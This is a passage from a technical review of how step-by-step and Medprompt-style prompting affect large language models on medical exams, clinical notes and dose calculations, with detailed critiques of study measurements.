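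InstructGPT is far behind current models. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scores 95.1% on MedQA, 86.1% on MedMCQA and 82.2% on PubMedQA. Newer results on exam questions are also more favorable to step-by-step prompting. *CLEAR* (2026) compared it with direct answering for 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of case questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. Most models improved with steps, and the effects were largest on MedQA. The exam evidence against the generic prompt therefore mostly concerns older models.

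### Clinical notes

The broadest evidence comes from *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using clinical text from health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks included choosing a diagnosis, extracting drugs or events with their details, answering questions and summarizing. One prompt asked for the answer in a fixed format with no explanation, and the other asked the model to solve the task step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result.

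Of the 95 models, 82 did worse with the step-by-step prompt. Of the 13 that improved, ten gained less than a point, and seven were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The scores below are averages over all 87 tasks.

| Model | Direct answering | Step-by-step prompting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 |
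| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 41.0 | 34.5 | −6.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 40.8 | 38.2 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 | 36.8 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (2507 version) | 34.1 | 36.2 | +2.2 |

Most of the drops are small, but their direction is consistent enough that chance is a poor explanation, even given that many of the models are closely related.

Wu and colleagues also report that stronger models lose less with chain-of-thought prompting, but this is true only of the loss as a percentage of each model's direct score. That loss was 5.8% for the strongest fifth of the models and 9.9% for the weakest fifth. In points, the strongest fifth lost more, with an average loss of about 2.4 points compared with less than 2 for the weakest, based on the scores listed for individual models. The percentages show the opposite pattern because a small drop is a large percentage of a low score, such as 20.

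DeepSeek-R1 reasons under both prompts, so the step-by-step prompt only adds a second, visible analysis. Ariel and colleagues showed for mathematics that reasoning in the baseline can hide a gain. Baseline reasoning does not explain why scores fell, however, because an analysis that only repeated the model's earlier reasoning should have left them unchanged.

### What the chains from clinical notes contained

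To find out why step-by-step prompting hurt performance, Wu and colleagues first examined the length of the reasoning chains. For each model and task, they sorted the answers into ten equal groups by the number of words in the chain, then compared the two prompts on the same items within each group. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% in the group with the shortest chains to roughly 15% in the group with the longest, while direct answers to the same items declined much less. The researchers infer that errors build up in longer chains. But a model may also write more when it is already struggling, in which case the length would not be causing the errors. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to set the length themselves.

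Another analysis measured how closely a chain kept to the medical content of the note. A program called cTAKES picked out the medical concepts in the input, $C_x$, and in the chain, $C_r$, and the researchers computed two shares:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|}$$

Suppose a note mentions six concepts and the chain of thought mentions four, three of them from the note. The overlap is 3/7, because the two texts share three of their seven distinct concepts, and the coverage is 3/6, because the chain includes three of the note's six. The loss from step-by-step prompting shrank as either measure rose. But scores for direct answering also rose, so the notes whose concepts a model repeats faithfully are probably easier.

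Chains of thought that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count, while those that led to right answers contained more names of diseases and treatments. Reasoning in steps greatly improves arithmetic, but tasks based on clinical notes rarely require calculation. The model has to find the right value among many, know what the abbreviation stands for and identify the date it belongs to, and writing the value down again does not help with any of that.

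For the last analysis, the researchers had o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, check four models' chains of thought for unsupported claims, omissions and incomplete reasoning. The models had been asked to predict whether a patient would die or to make a diagnosis. Unsupported claims appeared in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains, 23.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's, 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's and 27.5% of those from Me-LLaMA 70B, a medical model. Me-LLaMA also left out relevant facts in 87.8% of its chains, while the other three did so in 3% or less. It was trained mainly on medical questions and answers, which apparently did not prepare it for health records.

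A clinician reviewed a random 200 of these judgements and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged. In some chains, the model treated a patient's past condition as current. The review shows that the flagged errors were real, but it doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. Because a direct answer has no chain to check, the analysis also cannot show that a model would have avoided the error by answering directly.

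### Two limits of the clinical-notes study

Wu and colleagues did not optimise their prompts, because they wanted to measure the effect of step-by-step prompting alone. To check that the result did not depend on wording, they retested four models on five pairs of prompts, and the models lost between 2.0 and 3.1 points on average. But all five step-by-step prompts were generic. The most specific was an instruction to reason "like a clinical expert", the kind of phrase that had not helped InstructGPT. None included guidance on what to look for in a note, an exemplar or a definition. The study is strong evidence that a bare instruction fails on clinical text in many wordings, but it leaves open whether a composed prompt would succeed.

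The other limit is that the study scored free-text answers and summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. If the reference is "the patient should stop metformin before the scan" and the answer is "withhold metformin until after imaging", the advice is nearly the same, but the only shared word is "metformin". The reference has eight words and the answer has five, so the usual combined score for single words is 2 × 1 / (8 + 5), or about 0.15. If a model words its final answer differently after writing an analysis, its ROUGE score can fall even though the content is as good.

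Tasks such as diagnosis were scored by accuracy, so word overlap cannot account for the whole result. But the overall score combines these tasks with those scored by word overlap, so a loss of two or three points is hard to interpret. Format may also matter. In the analysis of medical concepts, the researchers kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when writing steps, which implies that some did not. A model that fails to follow the required format after a long analysis loses marks even if it interpreted the note correctly.

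### A medical model that did worse with steps

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on the 4,183 development questions of MedMCQA. If generic step-by-step prompts suited medicine at all, a model with medical training might be expected to benefit from them. The 4-billion-parameter version gave these results.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Share of answers that were option A (%) |
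|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, zero-shot | 47.6 | 45.9 |
| Step-by-step, zero-shot | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Direct answering, three exemplars | 35.7 | 76.0 |
| Step-by-step, three exemplars | 40.8 | 68.4 |
| Question and options only | 43.0 | 41.2 |
| Reading the option probabilities | 51.8 | not given |

Option A was correct for 32.2% of the questions, but every prompt chose it more often than that. Adding examples to the prompt made this position bias much worse. In the few-shot condition, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 5 points, a result the paper's title doesn't mention.

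In the zero-shot condition, the step-by-step prompt changed 750 correct answers to wrong ones and 512 wrong answers to correct ones, a net loss of 238 questions, or 5.7 percentage points. The paper also reports 1,511 questions that the model answered correctly with both prompts. These counts do not match the reported accuracies. They imply that direct answers were 54.1% correct (1,511 + 750 questions), but the reported figure is 47.6%. The implied step-by-step accuracy is too high by the same 6.5 points, so the mistake is probably in the 1,511 count, which would not affect the net loss.

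The researchers suggest that MedGemma learned patterns of medical reasoning in training and that explicit steps override them with something less reliable. On a question about which drug treats acute gout, the chain of thought included the fact that colchicine works for acute attacks, then discussed its side effects and ended with allopurinol, which the paper describes as contraindicated during an attack. On another question, the chain correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and its antidote, atropine, but the final choice was neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. The study did not run a general model on the same questions, so it cannot show that MedGemma's medical training is the reason for these errors.

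### How the output limit and the parser affect the result

Part of the loss has a more mundane explanation. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited every response to 256 tokens, or about 190 English words. A program then took the first text that looked like a valid answer.

One of the paper's printed examples is a question about a baby with a thick white patch in the mouth, which is candidiasis, option D. The model chose D when it answered directly. When prompted to reason in steps, it began going through the options in order and noted that the first, "A) Tuberculosis", is rare in children. It reached the length limit before concluding, and the study recorded its answer as A. The paper says the model selected tuberculosis, although the model had only argued against it. The paper lists the options for three of the spoiled answers, and the wrong choice is A in all three.

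Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that parsing cannot explain the loss, because the program found no answer in only 2.1% of step-by-step responses and 1.4% of direct ones. Scoring those responses as wrong explains very little of the loss. However, these rates cover only responses without any usable letter, and a chain that discusses the options by letter always has one. The baby's case did not count as a parsing failure for this reason.

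Other work shows that a 256-token limit is short for this purpose. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran two general models of similar size on the same 4,183 questions with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged about 360 tokens and Llama 3.1 8B's about 520. MedGemma may write less, but a limit of 256 would have cut off the average response from either model.

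The effect of a tight limit can be enormous. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 51.6% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems with a limit of 256 tokens, when 59% of its responses ran out of room, and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, express the accuracy of a model that reasons under a limit of $b$ tokens as

$$\text{Acc}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + \bigl(1 - F(b)\bigr)\,\alpha_t$$

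where $F(b)$ is the share of chains that finish within the limit, $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of the finished chains and $\alpha_t$ that of the unfinished ones. With 512 tokens, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains on GSM8K finished and 99.0% of those were correct, against 31.8% of the rest. The total is 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. Under the same limit but with its reasoning mode off, the model scored 93.1%.

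The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of MedGemma's 5.7-point loss came from misread chains. Assume that the parser read some chains as A regardless of content, and that the rest were as accurate as direct answers, at 47.6%. The misread chains would be correct 32.2% of the time, because that is how often A is the right option. If the other chains chose A as often as direct answers did, the rise in A answers from 45.9% to 52.3% means that about 12% of chains were misread. That would account for 0.12 × (47.6 − 32.2), or about 1.8 points. If the other chains had no bias towards A, about 30% were misread, which would account for about 4.6 points. On these assumptions, the output limit and the parser explain between a third and four fifths of the loss. Rerunning the experiment with a limit of 1,024 tokens would show how much they actually explain.

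The study's other scores also suggest a problem with the measurement. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives the same 4-billion-parameter model 55.7% on MedMCQA and 73.4% on PubMedQA, while Sadanandan and Behzadan obtained 47.6% and 45.8%. Always answering yes would score higher than their PubMedQA result. When they rotated the MedMCQA options by one place, accuracy fell to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing. Yet when they tested four orderings of the options to combine the votes, accuracy averaged 45.1%. The rotation experiment may have compared the new letters with the old answer key. If so, the paper's headline figure, that the model changed its answer 59.1% of the time after reordering, is also too high.

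Parsing can also distort results in the other direction, by exaggerating the gain from step-by-step prompting. When Ariel and colleagues asked a large Qwen model for only the final answer to GSM8K problems, it left out the required box around the answer in 31,129 of 38,251 responses. Strict scoring would have marked all of these wrong and made the gain look huge. To avoid this, the researchers scored the larger models with a method that also accepts correct answers in the wrong format. Three of them checked a sample of the answers that only this method accepted and judged 98.1% correct.

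### Missing knowledge or poor elicitation

The best result in the MedGemma study came from reading the probabilities of the option letters, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for MMLU. This method scored 51.8%, higher than any prompt. The model and questions were the same, so on some questions MedGemma gave the right option the highest probability but wrote a different answer when prompted. Those errors are failures of elicitation, because the model already ranked the right option first. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 64.5% with this method on 1,000 of the questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan compare this with the larger model's 38.2% for written answers, but that figure is from PubMedQA, so the 26-point gap compares scores from different tests.

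A better elicitation method does not replace medical knowledge. The smaller model still missed 48% of the questions when the researchers took its answers from the probabilities of the listed options. The larger model did much better with the same method, most likely because it has more medical knowledge. The method also works only when a question comes with a list of options.

Research on medical images suggests that the model may also be reasoning from an input it has misread. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), written steps helped Qwen3-VL on general image questions but lowered its accuracy on every medical set. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, it scored 71.9% with direct answers and 66.2% with steps. When the researchers marked the relevant region of each image and added an expert's description, it scored 84.4% with direct answers and 84.5% with steps. Two of the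 three other models showed the same pattern, but the third, Hulu-Med, still scored 10.7 points lower with steps.

This may also apply to clinical notes. If a chain of thought starts by treating an old diagnosis as current, it will go wrong even if the reasoning that follows is orderly, and an instruction to think step by step does not correct that misreading.

### Dose and risk-score calculation

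Some clinical tasks do have the kind of formal structure where written steps work best. Doctors often use calculators that apply a published formula or a points system. For example, the HEART score for patients with chest pain gives one point for an age of 45 to 64 and two points for a particular change on the electrocardiogram, so a 58-year-old with that change gets three points from these two items.

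*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 patient notes, each paired with a question about one of 55 such calculators. To answer, a model has to know the formula, find the right values in a note averaging about 530 words, and do the arithmetic. For most formulas, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference. For points systems, it has to match exactly. GPT-4 obtained these scores.

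| Type of calculation | Cases | Direct answering (%) | Steps, no example (%) | Steps, one solved example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | 240 | 34.6 | 71.3 | 77.5 |
| Laboratory values | 327 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 51.7 |
| Drug dosage | 40 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| Dates, such as a due date | 60 | 38.3 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Risk scores | 240 | 14.6 | 27.5 | 33.8 |
| Severity scores | 80 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
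| Diagnostic scores | 60 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 53.3 |
| All | 1,047 | 20.8 | 37.9 | 50.9 |

The generic instruction almost doubled GPT-4's score, so step-by-step prompting can help in medicine. The gains were largest for physical measurements, where GPT-4 evidently knew the formulas but needed steps to apply them. Drug dosage gained 25 points, though on only 40 cases. A solved example for the same calculator showed the model the formula or scoring rule, which helped most with laboratory values and diagnostic scores. As in arithmetic, weaker models gained less, and Mistral 7B rose only from 9.8% to 10.8% with steps and no example.

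In *The Limits of Prompt Engineering in Medical Problem-Solving*, Patel, Raut and colleagues (2023) found almost no benefit from a step-by-step prompt. On 500 multiple-choice calculation questions, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% with the direct prompt and 79.6% with the step-by-step one. But the direct prompt only said "Please answer the question" and allowed up to 700 tokens, so the model could show its working under either prompt. The questions, which GPT-4 wrote, also stated each problem without a long note to search. On MedCalc-Bench, where the direct prompt asked for no explanation, asking for steps raised GPT-3.5's score from 18.8% to 23.7%, and adding a solved example raised it to 34.9%.

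Later work on MedCalc-Bench shows that much of the difficulty was missing knowledge. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) put the calculator's formula or scoring rules into the prompt. On a corrected version of the set with 1,100 cases, this raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Adding instructions to extract the values and calculate step by step raised it only to 82.0%. For a newer version, GLM-4.7, the same instructions lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 84.0% on a sample of 275 cases. Both models could run Python code, and GLM-4.6V may have used it without being told to, so the extra instructions may have had few arithmetic errors left to fix.

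Krohn-Grimberghe then gave GPT-5.2, with search and tools, the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had failed, and it solved 140 of them. Combining the two models' results gives an accuracy of about 95%. Some of the remaining failures came from the benchmark. The audit found more than 20 errors in the original calculators, including a misspelt variable name that removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it.

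A model can also reach the correct final number through faulty steps. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) therefore graded formula choice, value extraction and arithmetic separately. Krohn-Grimberghe considers extraction the part closest to clinical reasoning, since a doctor can look up a formula but has to take the right value from the right admission. When the prompt includes the formula, extraction accounts for only about 3 to 5 points of the remaining errors. The most useful change for these tasks was therefore adding medical content to the prompt, which required neither a better way of asking for steps nor further training.

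### Reasoning only when a question calls for it

If steps help with calculations but not with recall, a system could use them selectively. Zhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells the model to decide whether a question requires reasoning, then either write out its reasoning steps or answer immediately. They compared this selective chain of thought with a prompt that always asks for steps, using four question sets, including HeadQA, which has 244 questions from Spanish health-care exams.

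| Question set | Model | Always steps (%) | Selective steps (%) | Change in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 64.0 | −7.8% |
| MedQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 54.6 | −14.0% |
| MedMCQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 56.7 | −3.3% |
| MedMCQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5 | 52.7 | −23.5% |
| PubMedQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 72.8 | +6.6% |
| PubMedQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 72.8 | −46.5% |
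| HeadQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9 | 68.0 | +1.0% |
| HeadQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0 | 71.7 | −19.0% |

Selective reasoning mainly saves computation. It reduced time by 13% to 45% in every case but usually lowered accuracy slightly. The only clear accuracy gain, Qwen's on HeadQA, amounts to 14 questions.

The results don't include direct answering, which limits what they show about the generic prompt. If answering every question directly had matched the selective method, the decision step would have added nothing, and if it had done much worse, that would have shown that the models can identify which questions need reasoning. Llama's token counts suggest that this ability is weak, at least in small models. On MedMCQA, where most questions test recall, Llama wrote only 3.3% fewer tokens with the selective method than when it always reasoned.

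Zhan and colleagues also set the length of the chain directly, which the clinical-notes study had not done. They told Qwen2.5-7B to reason in about 100 words, then 200, and so on up to 600. Accuracy rose until about 200 to 300 words and then declined. This supports the idea that long chains themselves do some harm and are not only a sign of hard questions. The best length for these exam questions is therefore roughly 270 to 400 tokens, more than the MedGemma experiment allowed.

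## Medprompt and prompts modelled on clinicians' reasoning

Generic prompts often failed on medical tasks, but some researchers think a better-designed prompt can draw out medical knowledge that the model already has. Nori and colleagues made the main case for this view in 2023 with Medprompt, a prompting method that brought GPT-4 to 90.2% on MedQA without changing its parameters, the first time a model had passed 90%. Only the solved questions that Medprompt draws on are specific to medicine. Other researchers wrote prompts that imitate how clinicians reach a diagnosis, but these mostly produced smaller gains or none.

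### How Medprompt works

Medprompt needs a set of training questions with known answers. A program goes through this set once to build a store of examples:

1. An embedding model converts each question into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought for the question and chooses an answer.
3. If the answer is right, the program stores the question, its embedding, the chain and the answer. If it is wrong, the program drops the question.

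The program then handles each test question as follows:

1. It embeds the test question and finds the five stored questions with the closest embeddings.
2. It puts those five into the prompt as exemplars, with their chains and answers, ahead of the test question.
3. It shuffles the test question's options, and GPT-4 writes a chain and an answer. This happens five times, with a new shuffle each time.
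4. It takes the most frequent of the five answers.

The measure of closeness is the cosine distance between the embedding $v_q$ of a stored question and the embedding $v_Q$ of the test question:

$$\text{dist}(v_q, v_Q) = 1 - \frac{\langle v_q, v_Q \rangle}{\lVert v_q \rVert \, \lVert v_Q \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies their vector lengths. This example uses two numbers per list, though real embeddings have many more. If the test question is (3, 4) and a stored question is (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For a stored question at (4, −3), the sum is 0 and the distance is 1, so the program would choose (4, 3) over it.

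Shuffling the answer options is meant to counter position bias. Votes go to an option's content rather than its letter, so if pectoralis minor is C in one run and A in the next, choosing it both times gives it two votes. A model that favours A will then spread its errors over several answers, and each wrong answer is less likely to win the vote.

The filter in the third preparation step checks only the final answer. A chain with a false statement in it stays in the store if it ends on the right option, as some of InstructGPT's chains did. Nori and colleagues accept this risk. They describe the second step in two ways. In one passage GPT-4 receives the correct answer along with the question, while in the algorithm it has to find the answer itself. The filter makes sense only in the second version, since a model that has seen the correct answer will rarely contradict it.

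If the algorithm is the accurate description, GPT-4 wrote all the stored reasoning, and the answer key was used only to choose which chains to keep. The result therefore supports the view that the knowledge was already in the model.

### What each component adds

Nori and colleagues measured each component's contribution by adding the components one at a time on MedQA. They credit written reasoning with 3.4 points, and exemplars and the shuffled vote with 2.2 points each. Microsoft's accompanying post, *The Power of Prompting*, gives the score at every stage. *OpenMedLM* (Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues, 2024) repeated the sequence with Yi 34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters.

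| Prompt | GPT-4 on MedQA (%) | Yi 34B on MedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7 | 58.4 |
| Random exemplars, answers only | 83.9 | 61.5 |
| Random exemplars with chains | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| Nearest exemplars with chains | 88.4 | 69.5 |
| Nearest exemplars, chains and shuffled vote | 90.2 | 72.6 |

By these figures, the shuffled vote added 1.8 points to GPT-4's score, not 2.2. The 2.2 figure probably comes from a version that used more compute, with 20 exemplars and 11 votes, and reached 90.6%, 2.2 points above the previous stage. Choosing the nearest exemplars instead of random ones added only 1.1 points.

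The size of each step depends on the order in which components are added, because they affect each other. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and call their order subjective. Averaging each component's contribution over every possible order (its Shapley value) would be fairer, but the number of combinations to run roughly doubles with each added component. Yi's scores on the medical subjects of MMLU illustrate the problem. Random exemplars raised its score from 72.6% to 77.3%, adding chains to them lowered it to 75.2%, and using the nearest exemplars with their chains raised it to 78.7%. Testing chains only with random exemplars would have suggested that written reasoning harms performance on these questions.

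The sequence also never tests "Let's think step by step" without exemplars, so it can't show whether GPT-4 needed exemplars once it was reasoning in writing. An anonymous manuscript, *Small Model Syndrome*, includes that condition for Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA. The model scored 64.0% with the instruction alone and 61.3% with five retrieved exemplars that included chains of thought. The manuscript is unpublished, but its 64.0% is close to the 64.7% that Zhan and colleagues obtained for the same model when it reasoned step by step on every question.

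MedGemma also did worse with exemplars, but voting helped. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked it 1,000 MedMCQA questions, each with the options in four different orders, and took the majority answer. This was right 49.0% of the time, compared with an average of 45.1% for a single order. The reasoning model o1-preview also did no better or worse with exemplars, and did better with voting. The shuffled vote is therefore the Medprompt component that transfers best to other models, while exemplars can help or harm.

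Voting also accounts for a large part of Medprompt's cost. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, estimate that running all 1,273 MedQA questions through GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, cost about $5 with exemplars alone and gave about 88% accuracy. Medprompt cost about $50 and gave about 92%.

### Expert-written and self-written chains

Clinicians wrote the chains of thought in Med-PaLM 2's exemplars. Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 those chains and, in a separate run, chains that GPT-4 had written. Both runs used five fixed exemplars and no voting. GPT-4 scored 83.8% on MedQA with the clinicians' chains and 86.9% with its own.

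The expert chains apparently added nothing, since GPT-4 scored 83.9% with random exemplars that contained only answers, practically the same as with the clinicians' reasoning. One reason may be that the experts' chains are shorter. The expert's chain for the runner's ribs is a single observation, while GPT-4's takes several steps. Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4's chains were generally longer and more detailed. They suggest that a model's own style of reasoning may suit it better, or that the experts' chains may rest on assumptions that don't hold for every question.

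The experiment can't separate these explanations. LaMDA also did worse on arithmetic with deliberately terse chains, so a fairer test would use clinician-written chains as long as GPT-4's. The clinicians had also written their chains for a different model. The result shows that an exemplar isn't necessarily good because an expert wrote it, and that GPT-4 didn't need a clinician to supply the reasoning.

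### The size of the gain

Nori and colleagues compare Medprompt with GPT-4's earlier five-shot score on MedQA, 81.4%, and with Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%. Near the top of the scale, the share of errors removed gives a better idea of the improvement than the difference in points:

$$\frac{(100 - 81.4) - (100 - 90.2)}{100 - 81.4} = \frac{18.6 - 9.8}{18.6} \approx 47\%$$

Medprompt's error rate was about 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's (9.8% against 13.5%). Of the 1,273 questions, five-shot GPT-4 missed about 237, Med-PaLM 2 about 172 and Medprompt about 125.

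The 47% reduction in errors probably overstates the prompt's effect. According to Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, the 81.4% baseline comes from the first release of GPT-4, while Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. The 83.9% in the table above, also for random exemplars with answers only, probably comes from Turbo. Against that baseline, errors fell from 16.1% to 9.8%, a reduction of 39%.

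Medprompt's gains over five-shot GPT-4 were similar on other benchmarks, from 72.4% to 79.1% on MedMCQA and from 75.2% to 82.0% on PubMedQA. Its margin over Med-PaLM 2 varied much more, from 6.8 points on MedMCQA to 0.2 points on PubMedQA, or one question in 500. The two tied at 95.2% on MMLU's professional medicine questions.

### The held-out test

Researchers who try many prompts on the same questions can end up with one that works well only on those questions. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each of their nine question sets and did not look at it until Medprompt was final. GPT-4 with Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions used during development and 91.3% on the held-out ones, and it did better on the held-out questions in six of the nine sets. This is good evidence that they had not tuned the method to particular questions.

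The test can't show whether GPT-4's training data included the questions, because the held-out ones come from the same public sources as the rest. Nori and colleagues had earlier checked for memorised questions and found none, but they note that such a check can't rule out memorisation. Memorisation would also raise the baseline score, so it is a poor explanation for a gain.

Stronger evidence comes from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the tested version of GPT-4 Turbo was released. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues gave the model 275 of the questions in Japanese. It scored 87.3% with five exemplars and 92.7% with Medprompt, a difference of about 15 questions.

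### Whether this is domain adaptation

Medprompt works about as well outside medicine. Nori and colleagues ran it unchanged on eight more question sets. Six were MMLU subjects (electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology) and two were sets of questions for the American nursing licence. The average gain over zero-shot prompting was 7.3 points on these eight sets and 7.1 points on the nine medical ones. The nursing questions are close to medicine, but the other six sets are enough to show that the method is general.

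Only Medprompt's store of solved example questions adapts it to medicine. A version for law would use the same program with a different store. On MedQA, randomly chosen examples raised GPT-4's score by 2.2 points, and choosing the examples most similar to each question added another 1.1. The examples therefore account for about 3.3 points of the 8.5-point gain, and written reasoning and voting account for the other 5.2. This split is rough because the reasoning step also depended on the examples.

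Medprompt therefore weakens the claim that medicine needs a specially written prompt. Whether it also weakens the claim that a model needs medical training depends on the model. GPT-4 evidently learned a lot of medicine from general text. Maharjan and colleagues present their results as a success for prompting, because Yi 34B with the full recipe beat Meditron 70B, a model with extra medical training, on three of four question sets. On MedQA the scores were 72.6% and 70.2%. But the two were built on different base models. Llama 2 70B, Meditron's base model, rose from 46.4% to 67.2% with the same recipe and was still behind Meditron on all four sets, even though Meditron used a simpler prompt with random exemplars. When the base model is the same, medical training seems to add something that the prompt did not.

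Medprompt also depends on the kind of task, because it needs a large pool of solved questions similar to the test question and a short list of answer options, which it shuffles while counting how often the model picks each one. Nori and colleagues suggest that for free text a program could choose the answer whose embedding lies closest to all the others, but they didn't test this. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) reports that Medprompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in listing possible diagnoses for clinical cases from 71.1% to 56.0%.

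### Diagnostic reasoning prompts

Medprompt leaves the style of reasoning to the model. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to do better if they reasoned as clinicians do. They took MedQA questions from Steps 2 and 3 that ask for a diagnosis and removed the answer options, so the model had to name the disease. They developed their prompts on 95 questions and tested them on 518 others. Two physicians graded the answers to each question without knowing which prompt had produced them.

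All five prompts contain the same two solved cases and differ in the instruction and the reasoning. One case is an 80-year-old woman who becomes breathless and confused shortly after hip surgery and has petechiae, tiny spots of bleeding, on her chest. She has a fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow gets into the blood and blocks small vessels. The plain step-by-step prompt lists the surgery, the petechiae and the new need for oxygen and names the disease. The other four reach it in these ways:

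- *Differential diagnosis*: list six possible causes of breathlessness after bone surgery, then use the petechiae to choose among them.
- *Intuitive reasoning*: match the cluster of findings directly to a disease.
- *Analytic reasoning*: explain each finding through physiology, for example confusion by fat that blocks small vessels in the brain.
- *Bayesian reasoning*: start from the probability of the disease and raise it with each finding.

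| Prompt | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 46 | 76 |
| Intuitive | 48 | 77 |
| Analytic | 40 | 78 |
| Differential diagnosis | 38 | 78 |
| Bayesian | 42 | 72 |

GPT-3.5 scored 31% without any steps, so writing out its reasoning helped, but imitating clinicians' reasoning mostly did not. It did significantly worse with the analytic and differential-diagnosis prompts than with the plain prompt. For GPT-4, none of the four clinical prompts differed significantly from the plain prompt. Savage and colleagues then gave GPT-4 about 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It solved 38% with the plain prompt and 34% with the differential-diagnosis prompt, which was not a significant difference.

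The weak Bayesian result may have to do with how the exemplars present the method. Bayes' rule has a simple form in odds, where a probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. In the exemplar, petechiae raise the probability of fat embolism from 0.05% to 5%. The odds go from about 0.0005 to 0.053, so petechiae would have to be about 105 times as common in patients with a fat embolism. The exemplar gives only the probabilities before and after, without the ratio, so the model learns to write plausible percentages without calculating them. The second Bayesian exemplar also contains a slip. It ends with a 55% probability of myocardial infarction (a heart attack), but then concludes that the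 patient has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation that can follow one.

Savage and colleagues offer three explanations for GPT-4's lack of improvement. It may reach answers differently from a clinician, so a clinician's method may not help it. It may settle on a diagnosis and then write the reasoning in whatever style the prompt calls for. Or it may already have been using the short case descriptions as fully as they allow. The last explanation is hard to reconcile with the journal cases, where GPT-4 had far more room to improve and still did no better. Prompt development had also hinted at the outcome, since GPT-3.5 did better on the 95 development questions when a prompt encouraged steps without specifying them.

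They still see a use for clinical prompts, because a doctor can check reasoning in a familiar form. Two physicians read 100 of GPT-4's differential-diagnosis rationales without seeing the question or the correct answer, and found false logic or inaccuracies in 65% of those that led to wrong diagnoses and 18% of those that led to right ones. If 78 of the 100 diagnoses were right, as the overall accuracy implies, then about 14 right diagnoses and 14 wrong ones had a flawed rationale. A diagnosis with a flawed rationale would therefore have about an even chance of being wrong. If no flaw was found, the chance that the diagnosis was right would rise from 78% to about 89%. That is helpful to a doctor, but roughly one in nine of these diagnoses would still be wrong.

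Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, reused the five prompts to measure how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same case repeatedly. They ran each prompt 100 times per case on three models, using the 518 exam questions and the cases of 90 patients with rare diseases. GPT-4's answers were most similar in meaning with the Bayesian prompt, which had given it the lowest accuracy in the earlier study. Across prompts, consistency did not correspond to accuracy, so a doctor can't assume an answer is correct because the model repeats it.

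### A prompt for questions without options

Nachane, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2024), in *Few shot chain-of-thought driven reasoning to prompt LLMs*, argue that the usual exemplars suit exams rather than consultations. They started from the five-shot prompt of Liévin and colleagues, in which the chain copies out the relevant facts and then accepts or rejects the answer options in order, whereas a clinician has no options to go through. Their prompt, CLINICR, has five exemplars written by medical professionals, in which the chain considers one finding at a time and adds or removes possible diagnoses.

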